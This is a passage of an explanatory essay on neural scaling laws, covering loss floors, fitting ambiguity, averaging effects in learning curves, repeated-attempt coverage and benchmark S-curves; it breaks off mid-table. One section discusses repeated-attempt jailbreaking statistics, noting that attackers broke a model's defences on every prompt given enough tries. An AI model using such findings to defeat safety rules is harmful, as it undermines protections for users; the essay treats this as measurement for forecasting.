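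*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit no floor. This agreement is weaker evidence for a universal constant than it looks, because the studies trained similar models on similar text, so a similar share of their loss probably lay above the floor. The pure power laws in the survey have r² values such as 0.983 and 0.9992, which do not rule out a gentle bend.

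The floor also limits how long loss can keep falling at a steady rate. A power law without a floor implies that loss falls 7% a year when compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, loss would drop from 2.5 to below a floor of 2.0 in a little over three years.

### How the floor and the exponent trade off

No model has reached the floor, so analysts have to infer it from the curvature of the losses across model sizes. A higher floor with a steeper exponent produces nearly the same curvature as a lower floor with a shallower one. For example, the formula 2.0 + N^(−0.3) generated the losses of the three smallest models in the table above, but 1.8 + 1.18·N^(−0.21) reproduces them to within about 1%. Under the second formula, a model about 18,000 times the size of the smallest would reach a loss of 1.95. No model could reach that loss under the first formula, because its floor is 2.0.

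The same trade-off appears in Hoffmann's data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, added a constant to every model's parameter count, from about −40 million to +40 million, and refitted the law to the same losses. The fitted floor rose from 1.565 to 1.897 and the parameter exponent from 0.199 to 0.481. The constant is a much larger fraction of the parameter count for a 42-million-parameter model than for one with 16 billion, so it bends the small end of the curve. The fit compensates by changing both the floor and the exponent.

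Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) measured how much this ambiguity matters for extrapolation. The usual procedure starts an optimiser from a grid of guesses and keeps the best result, which doesn't establish whether a better or very different fit exists. They wrote a search that splits the parameter space into boxes and discards any box that provably cannot contain a good fit. On an artificial ladder, they found two laws that both fitted within 1% of the optimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the ladder, they differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

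They then turned to four real ladders, including the Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3. Among laws that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returned, the compute needed for the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure's fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. The full spread could be wider, because for the real ladders they had to use a search that may have missed some of the extreme laws.

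*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to many model families and found that three combinations of its five parameters accounted for 99.49% of the variation between the fits. In most families, the coefficient A rose with its exponent α, and B rose with β. A published exponent therefore means little without the coefficient and floor fitted alongside it.

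### Why the two teams disagreed about data

The two teams turned out to disagree about the best ratio of data to parameters mostly because they counted parameters and compute differently and trained their models differently. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) note that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of both counts, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The embedding is a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded it because models of different depths then fell on a single line.

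Whether the parameter count includes the embedding matters because the embedding makes up much more of a small model than of a large one. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters outside the embedding and 26 million in it. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embedding is about 5% of the total. As models get larger, the count without the embedding therefore grows faster than the full count, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute.

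Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, retrained models under Kaplan's conditions, matching the batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the last layer out of the parameter count. Their exponent for the best model size against compute came close to 0.88, a value they took from another fit in Kaplan's paper. When they changed those training and counting choices, they could reproduce Hoffmann's result instead.

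A training detail such as the learning-rate schedule can change the slope of a fitted scaling law. Engineers gradually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, at the start of training. In Kaplan's setup this warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. A 50-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter sees only a billion tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did. A long warmup makes short runs look worse than they should, so at small compute budgets the best choice appears to be a smaller model trained on more data. This penalty shrinks as budgets grow, so the best model size appears to rise with budget more steeply than it should.

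Hoffmann's own fit also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce its parameters. DeepMind never released the raw results, so they extracted 245 data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. Hoffmann's published formula fitted those points poorly. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because the optimiser had stopped too early during the resampling that produced them.

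The estimate of about 20 tokens per parameter nevertheless holds under different readings of Hoffmann's paper. Schaeffer and colleagues found three possible readings of its parameter counts, which differed by as much as 15.2%, and all three gave about the same ratio. Other teams have replicated the finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, although the best ratio seems to be lower for higher-quality data. The best ratio is easier to estimate than the loss floor because the fitted models include some with higher ratios and some with lower ones. When Li and colleagues refitted the law using only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for large budgets came out below 18, and when they used only models with at least 22, it came out above 22.

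### What scaling-law papers leave out

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a power law. Most did not give enough detail to repeat the fit.

| Detail reported | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| How they evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

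Most of the papers did not meaningfully check the fitted law. Those that did usually extrapolated it to a model a few orders of magnitude larger and checked whether that model fell on the curve. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

Many papers took logarithms and fitted a straight line. Li and colleagues advise against this because taking logarithms changes the distribution of the errors. If the loss has a nonzero floor, the logarithm also straightens the curve only after the analyst subtracts the floor, which is one of the unknowns.

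The researchers also tested these choices on the recovered Chinchilla data, on Porian's data and on models of their own. Every choice they varied affected the result, including the learning rate, the starting guesses, the optimiser and whether they used losses from the middle of training. Fitting Kaplan's combined formula for size and data consistently gave the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect part of the difficulty was that Kaplan's paper reported so little about its procedure. Loss falls smoothly with scale in every data set, so the curves are not artifacts, but the numbers in the formula partly reflect the fitting procedure.

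### Rival curves on held-out data

An out-of-sample test can show whether a more flexible formula earns its extra parameters. Caballero and colleagues proposed a broken power law, which joins several power laws with different exponents:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ).

Here a is the floor and c₀ is the first exponent. For each break i, dᵢ sets the location, cᵢ sets the change in exponent, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor.

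They tested the formulas on a public collection of learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data. They fitted each formula to the results from smaller training sets and used it to predict the error for larger ones. The broken power law predicted best on 15 of 20 language tasks and 69% of image tasks. Ten of the language tasks measured a model's own loss, and on these most of the improvement came from adding the floor.

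| Curve | Typical error on language-model loss (five model sizes) | Typical error on translation loss (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.6–1.7% | 17–26% |
| Power law with a floor | 0.03–0.17% | 1.0–5.6% |
| Floor and a delayed start | 0.06–0.45% | 1.7–8.9% |
| Floor and a starting level set by random guessing | 0.03–0.15% | 0.8–4.4% |
| Broken power law with a floor | 0.04–0.10% | 0.1–1.7% |

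For language-model loss, adding the floor cut the error at least tenfold for all but one model size in the published results, depending slightly on rounding. With the floor included, the breaks helped little. For translation, they still made a substantial difference in most cases.

All five candidates are versions of a power law, so the comparison did not include an exponential. Even without a formal test, Kaplan's data rule out a simple exponential approach to a floor, L = c + a·e^(−bN), because that curve completes the middle 80% of its fall while N grows about 22-fold, whereas Kaplan's loss kept falling over six orders of magnitude. A logarithmic curve is harder to exclude because a power law with an exponent of 0.05 stays within about 1.5% of one over a thousandfold range.

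*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, May 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs at once, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. The new formula made the best predictions on eight of nine language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks, while Hoffmann's formula was best on none. On Hoffmann's data, the new formula's error on held-out loss was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for Hoffmann's. For transformers trained at a constant learning rate, the errors were 0.8% and 7.2%.

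The formula extrapolates better because of its structure as well as its flexibility. Simplified versions that can in principle approximate the same curves extrapolated worse on most tasks. But the formula has many constants, which make it hard to interpret, and easy to misuse when fitted to a small set of training runs.

Neither formula can predict a sharp break. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit addition, where the error starts to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Their 2022 formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without noise, the fit still needed data up to 415 examples, almost exactly where the break began.

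### How much noise a fit has to contend with

Choshen and colleagues collected data on 1.9 million training steps from 485 models and used it to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. They report that training the same architecture again from a different random starting point can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4%. The simplest alternative, which assumes that a large model will do no better than the best small one, was off by 18% on average.

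Noise differs between projects, since the language-model curves could not have errors of 0.1% if every run varied by several per cent. A single bad run can still distort the fit to a small ladder, and Choshen and colleagues found that cross-validation did not detect such runs. They recommend using at least five models and consider training several small models a better use of compute than training one large one. Dropping the first 10 billion tokens of training also helped, cutting errors for the OPT and Pythia families from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

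Because the loss curve is so flat, a formula that predicts loss with small errors can make large errors in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the apparent exponent is 0.05, lowering the loss by 3.5% takes about twice the compute. If the exponent is 0.018, as in the fourth row of the earlier table, the same reduction takes about seven times as much.

### Description, extrapolation and law

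A power law with a floor describes language-model loss to within a few per cent over many orders of magnitude, and some curves to within a fraction of a per cent. Pure power laws describe it less well because their exponent depends on how close the models are to the floor. Broken and multi-variable forms are more accurate, but for a single well-behaved loss curve the improvement is often smaller than the noise.

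Fitted scaling laws have a mixed record of predicting the loss of larger models. The best-known success is GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted its final loss. Predictions for Meta's OPT were much worse. Choshen and colleagues took part of the formula from earlier work on other models and predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter version. Their errors were 37%, 25% and 15% when they used models of up to 8.7 billion, 13 billion and 30 billion parameters. The same method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter ones to within 1%.

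OpenAI could control the conditions that make such forecasts work, since one team trained all the models the same way and checked only one number at the end. Mlodozeniec and Frei's results show why the same formula is risky for estimating, for example, how much compute a loss of 2.0 would take. A forecaster should report the range of estimates from all the laws that fit about equally well, instead of the estimate from the one law that an optimiser happened to return.

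The case for calling the relation a law is the weakest of the three. Its exponents depend on the data, the training recipe and how researchers count parameters, whereas a physical law would have the same exponent wherever it applied. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so have no fundamental meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the relation as a local empirical model for the same reason.

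*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for training data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. The prediction has no adjustable parameters and was consistent with the curves of the trained models. If the prediction held for other data sets, the exponent would have an explanation independent of any particular fit. Other theories derive power laws from mixtures of many skills or problems, each with a simpler curve.

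### Why a smooth loss does not settle the shape of capability

Even if we knew the loss curve exactly, we would not know how capability grows, because capability may depend on loss in many ways. In the earlier table, the loss above the floor halves with each tenfold increase in size. A measure of ability proportional to 1/(L − c) would therefore double with each tenfold increase, following a power law that never levels off. Another measure, the typical probability of the right token, e^(−L), also improves whenever loss falls, but it saturates. Over the same five models it rises from 5.0% to 8.2%, 10.5%, 11.9% and 12.7%, and it can never exceed 13.5%.

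Experiments confirm that loss and ability can follow different trends. Li and colleagues cite Neumann and Gros, who found a power law for game-playing systems using Elo ratings, which are based on game results, but could not fit one to test loss. Caballero and colleagues found that performance on individual tasks was harder to predict than loss and sometimes got worse before it got better. Benchmark scores can also jump while loss falls smoothly.

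A large improvement in a particular skill can barely change the loss, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with that skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and that a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 0.1%, a loss of about 7, to predicting them perfectly. The average loss falls by only 0.0007. If the loss was 2.5, that is a change of 0.03%, about a hundredth of the difference that a new random initialization can make.

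## Repeated attempts and power laws made by averaging

Training loss is an average over tokens, and an average can follow a different kind of curve from the quantities being averaged. A power law can fit a group's average well even if it fits none of the group's members. Psychologists discovered this in data on practice, and averaging produces power laws in the same way when language models get thousands of attempts at a problem.

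### The law of practice and its repeal

People get faster at a task as they practise it, with large gains at first and small ones later. In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that a power law describes this speed-up for many kinds of skill. If T is the time a person takes on the Nth trial,

T = A + B·N^(−c).

A is the fastest time the person could ever reach, and the rest of the formula is the gap that practice closes. The main alternative was an exponential, T = A + B·e^(−cN), in which every trial removes the same percentage of the remaining gap. Under the power law, that percentage shrinks as 1/N, so it is ten times smaller at trial 100 than at trial 10.

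Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) compared the power law with the exponential in *The Power Law Repealed*. They collected 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and fitted the curves to individual learners in individual conditions. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set. Averaging biased the comparison towards the power law.

For example, if one learner halves its remaining gap every 10 trials and another does so every 100, the first closes 6.7% of its gap per trial and the second 0.7%. If both start with the same gap, their average gap at first shrinks by 3.7% per trial. After 100 trials, the fast learner has almost no gap left, the slow learner still has half of its gap, and the average shrinks by only 0.7% per trial. The average gap therefore shrinks by a smaller percentage over time, as in a power law, even though each learner's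 own percentage stays constant.

Averaging exponential forgetting curves across people can produce an exact power law. If people forget at different exponential rates r, and those rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale 1, the average of e^(−rt) is (1 + t)^(−a). *Power laws of learning and forgetting* recommends the same formula for the probability of remembering something after a time t, because the simpler t^(−a) exceeds 1 when t is less than 1.

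Heathcote and Mewhort had also observed earlier that most power-law fits left out A, and that exponentials might fit better with it included, according to the psychologist Anderson's (1999) summary of the dispute. Leaving out A is the same mistake as fitting a loss curve without its floor.

Later evidence has also weakened the case for the plain exponential. It assumes that improvement is fastest at the start, but some learners begin slowly. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) used a statistical model that pools information across people without averaging their curves. It found support for an exponential with a delay in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. A factory manager could still use the power law to forecast the average speed of a workforce, but it would be a poor guide to how any one worker learns.

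### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. They used five tasks: 128 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, 130 problems from MiniF2F that require a computer-checked proof, programming contest problems, and real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They limited SWE-bench Lite to 250 attempts per bug because each attempt was a long exchange between the model and its tools.

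The gains were large. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from fixing 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt to 56% with 250. On MATH, the small model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that most of the curves approximately followed

ln c = −A·k^(−b),

where c is coverage and k is the number of attempts. Once a model has solved most of the problems, −ln c is nearly equal to the share it has not solved, so the unsolved share falls as a power law. The fits were looser than those for training loss, and the proof problems departed from the formula most clearly.

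High coverage helps a user only if someone or something can recognise a correct answer. Proof checkers and software tests do this automatically, but a user without the answer key has no such checker for MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The power law in attempts therefore describes how often a model produces at least one correct answer, which may be far more often than a user can identify one.

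### How exponentials add up to a power law

A power law would be surprising for any single problem, because if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this exponential fall on individual problems in data from Brown's team and in a study by Hughes and colleagues of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules.

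The power law comes from differences between problems. Suppose that p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1)/B(a, b), where the beta function B(a, b) makes the total probability 1. The average share of problems unsolved after k attempts is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1)/B(a, b) dp = B(a, b + k)/B(a, b).

The factor (1 − p)^k merely adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another beta function. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, the result is

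Γ(a + b)·Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b)·Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)]·k^(−a) for large k.

The exponent depends only on a, which controls how many problems have a p close to zero.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the average chance of success on one attempt is a third, yet about 9% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000. By comparison, a problem with p = 0.05 has only a 0.6% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts. In this distribution, the share of problems with p below x is √x. The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, which make up about 1/√k of all problems. Each hundredfold increase in attempts therefore cuts the unsolved share by a factor of ten.

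Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) for large k if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The shape of the distribution elsewhere does not affect the exponent. Adding easy problems to a benchmark would therefore lower the whole curve without changing its eventual slope, but removing the hardest problems could destroy the power law.

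### Where the power law ends

The power law holds only if the benchmark has problems with ever smaller p, and a real benchmark may not. The table below gives the share of problems unsolved under five assumptions about p. The lognormal has a median of 0.001, and the standard deviation of ln p is 2.

| Attempts | Every p = 0.05 | Beta(0.5, 1) | Same Beta, no p below 0.001 | Same Beta, but p = 0 for 2% of problems | Lognormal |
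|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 27% | 25% | 28% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 11% | 77% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.001% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 41% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.9% | Under 0.001% | 2.9% | 11% |
| 100,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Every finite benchmark has a smallest p, and its curve drops exponentially once k is well above 1/p for that value. Hughes and colleagues had found that the attack failure rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that attackers broke the model's defences on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of very resistant prompts. If the values of p for 128 problems were drawn from Beta(0.5, 1), the formula would give only about one unsolved problem after 10,000 attempts, and the end of the curve would depend on that problem.

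Impossible problems instead make the curve level off. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and the exception had a wrong answer in the key. All the Pythia models scored zero on the programming contests even after 10,000 attempts. This doesn't prove that p is exactly zero, because a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts could still have a p as high as about 0.03%.

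Faulty tests can also change the part of the distribution that matters most. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. A wrong solution that occasionally passes gives an otherwise unsolvable problem a small positive p. In the programming contests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, which lowers p.

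If p has a lognormal spread, the unsolved share bends steadily downwards on a log-log plot, without a sudden drop or a plateau, because the density of p near zero shrinks faster than any power of p. In the table, the local exponent is 0.27 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, 0.58 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 0.98 between 10,000 and 100,000. Extending the line from the 1,000-to-10,000 range to a million attempts would overestimate the number of unsolved problems by a factor of about 18. For jailbreaks, this mistake would make a model look much safer than it was.

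### Fitting the difficulty of problems

Tests for power-law distributions apply more directly to this trend than to any other AI trend. The average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is 1/p. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the density of 1/p falls as a power law with exponent α = 1 + b. An analyst could therefore use a likelihood ratio test to compare a power law with a lognormal, treating each problem as one data point.

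Schaeffer and colleagues did not run that test. They fitted a Beta-like distribution with an adjustable maximum to seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and to several commercial and open models on 159 harmful prompts. The distributions fit the data well. The exponents they implied agreed closely with those from lines fitted to the average curves for MATH, but less closely for the jailbreaks, possibly because Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a prompt once an attack had worked.

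Neither check can rule out a lognormal, because data with a gentle bend could pass both. The samples are also far smaller than the roughly 20,000 observations that Virkar and Clauset needed in their simulations, and only the hardest of the 128 problems are informative about the tail. Adding problems would help more than testing more models on the same ones, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

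The exponents for Pythia give another reason for caution. They rise steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Yet Brown and colleagues found that models of one family have coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis of attempts, and a sideways shift cannot change the exponent of a true power law. Such a shift would occur if a larger model multiplied every small p by the same factor, because (1 − p)^k is about e^(−pk) when p is small, and this depends only on the product pk.

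The two findings are compatible if the exponents are local slopes of a curve that has not yet become straight. When success is rare, doubling the attempts roughly doubles coverage whatever the distribution of p. This alone gives −ln c a log-log slope of about −1/|ln c|, or −0.12 at a coverage of 0.03%, where the fitted curve for the smallest Pythia model starts. That curve reaches only 26% after 10,000 attempts, against 87% for the largest model. The theorem about exponents applies when few problems remain unsolved, so the smaller models' exponents depend partly on how far along the curve those models had got.

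*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identified several flaws in the usual method of fitting a line to the logged averages. The averages for different k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. Some data sets may not follow a power law at all, and where one holds, it may not show until k is large. For example, if the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9·k^(−1) + 0.1·k^(−0.2), it falls with an exponent of about 0.8 between one and ten attempts, but the k^(−0.2) term eventually dominates. Extending the early slope to 10,000 attempts predicts 0.05% unsolved, whereas the true figure is 1.6%.

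Kazdan and colleagues also criticised the method that Schaeffer and colleagues, some of them the same people, had used to fit the distribution. It sorted the estimated success rates into bins that were wide in the wrong places, and gave too much weight to very hard problems. They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts. If a problem has s successes in n attempts, its likelihood is

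C(n, s)·B(s + a, n − s + b)/B(a, b),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. This handles problems with no successes without having to pretend that their p is zero. They tested the method out of sample, by fitting it to a small budget of attempts and comparing its forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. It forecast as well as or better than the older methods for every model, budget and number of attempts they tried. This is good evidence for the Beta as a forecasting tool up to about 1,000 attempts, the range they were interested in. It is weaker evidence about the density of p near zero, which decides what happens after millions of attempts.

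All of these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. A model that reads the error message from its last attempt, or an attacker who adapts a prompt after each refusal, changes p between attempts. The probability of failing a single problem may then not fall exponentially, and the derivation no longer applies.

It is unclear why benchmarks would have the right kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If they are right, the exponent reflects how people build and select benchmarks as much as it reflects the models. The power law would still be a real feature of the average, but the next benchmark might not follow the same one.

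### A mixture of skills behind the loss curve

The same idea may explain why training loss follows a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a language model learns many separate skills or facts, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful quanta first. The paper also assumes that the share of predictions that depend on the kth most useful quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

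If learning a quantum lowers the loss on the predictions that use it from b to a, a model with the first n quanta still has the higher loss on all the predictions that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives

L − a ∝ (b − a) · Σ k^(−(α+1)) over k > n ≈ (b − a) · n^(−α)/α.

The result is a power law with a floor at a, even though the loss on each quantum falls in a single step. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the parameter exponent is α. The data exponent is different because a model has to see a quantum often enough to learn it. The number of training examples needed to learn the nth quantum is proportional to n^(α+1), so the data exponent is α/(α + 1).

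Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task with this structure. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string added up to an odd number. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, at different points, while their average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This showed that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had chosen the power-law frequencies themselves.

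Evidence from real language models is mixed. Across six Pythia models, loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that quantum frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.083. Michaud and colleagues left a seventh, larger model out of this estimate, which did not fit the loss trend. They grouped predictions by how they affected the model's parameters during training, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed a power law of this kind. Some tokens became easy to predict at one particular model size, as the theory predicts, but most improved at several sizes. If each token depended on only one quantum, the distribution of losses would also have separate peaks for learned and unlearned quanta, but it did not.

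They explain the gradual improvements by supposing that most tokens use several quanta. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since enough small steps can reproduce any smooth curve. The relation between the exponents is a sharper test. If the exponent for parameters is α, the theory predicts α/(α + 1) for data, which is smaller for any positive α, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse. Their exponent was 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, where the theory predicts 0.071 for data. Their fits had no floor, which distorts both exponents. Hoffmann's fits included one and gave roughly equal exponents of about 0.3, where the theory predicts 0.23 for data.

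*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The quantization model can accurately predict the exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the one for training steps. As an alternative, the paper proposes the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, so rare skills do not take disproportionately long. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results. However, both models predict that the loss does not improve with size when skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, which disagrees with observation. The paper introduces the Geometry model to produce more realistic exponents in that case.

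Researchers could seriously undermine a mixture theory by identifying skills without using the loss curve and finding that their frequencies do not fall at the required rate. The quantization model would also be less plausible if models of different sizes learned the same skills in very different orders, because its sum assumes one shared order. The most direct experiment would change the training text to make rare skills more common, then check whether the loss exponent fell by the predicted amount. If the exponent stayed the same, skill frequencies could not determine it.

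## Benchmark scores, capability indices and changes of slope

Most claims about the pace of AI progress rest on benchmark scores, not training loss. A score can't go above 100%, and benchmark makers deliberately write tests that current models do badly on, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. These two facts largely determine the shape of a score's curve over time before anyone measures a model.

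### Why scores trace an S

Suppose a model has ability θ, a benchmark has difficulty D, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − D))). The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty and levels off as ability moves far above or below it. In the table, ability rises from D − 4 to D + 4 over eight years at a steady rate, an increasing rate (with the square of elapsed time) or a decreasing rate (with the logarithm of elapsed time).

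| Year | Steady ability growth | Accelerating growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| 2 | 12% | 3% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 74% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 87% |
| 6 | 88% | 62% | 96% |
| 8 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The scores in all three columns follow an S-shaped curve. In the steady column, the score gains 38 points between years 4 and 6 and only 10 in the next two years, although ability rises by two units in both periods. In the slowing column, the score gains more in the second year than in the first, while ability gains less. A score that flattens near 100% is therefore not evidence that progress is slowing. A score that stalls at 60% is better evidence of a slowdown, though flawed questions can also cause a stall.

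Epoch AI finds that benchmarks now tend to saturate within one to three years. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model, released in autumn 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports a rise from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability, so it doesn't show how much better Astra is. On the harder ExploitGym, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, which leaves room to measure the next model too.

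### How a scoring rule creates a jump

All-or-nothing scoring makes the S-curve much steeper. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 12% to 82%. The next table shows a model whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error per step | Average share of steps right | Tasks with all 20 steps right |
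|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 98.8% | 78% |

The numbers are all correct, but the same model's progress looks steady when the error column is plotted on a logarithmic axis, seems to slow down when measured by the share of steps it gets right, and seems to take off suddenly in the last column.

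This effect was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced GPT-3's apparent jumps in arithmetic to the same cause, and they produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

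Their reply holds for the cases they examined, and a jump in a score is no longer good evidence of a jump in ability. But not every sharp change is an artifact. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on addition and found a real break in how fast the error fell, which no formula predicted from the earlier points. A jump in a score can also matter in practice. A customer who needs all 20 steps right gets almost nothing from the model in year 1 and a useful tool in year 4, and scoring with partial credit would hide that difference.

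### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Since any single benchmark saturates, a long trend needs several of them joined end to end. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with an item response model, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The model estimates three kinds of number together: a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is

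score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A steep slope means that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates models well but only over a narrow range of capability.

Models scored on different benchmarks can be compared if some models were scored on both. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy one, model Y scores 95% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, and model Z scores 73% on the hard one. The formula puts Y 2.9 units above X and Z 2.0 units above Y, so Z is 4.9 units above X.

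Epoch AI lists 41 benchmarks in the index and includes a model only if it has results on at least four of them. It fits all the results jointly, so a model's score can shift when other models' results come in. The units are arbitrary, chosen to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, however, so that a move from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

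Those intervals come from the link function, the assumed curve that turns a gap between capability and difficulty into a score. The logistic curve is the conventional choice, but other S-shaped curves would also work. The table gives the distances between the same four scores under three link functions, each in its own units.

| Link function | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% | Apparent progress |
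|---|---|---|---|---|
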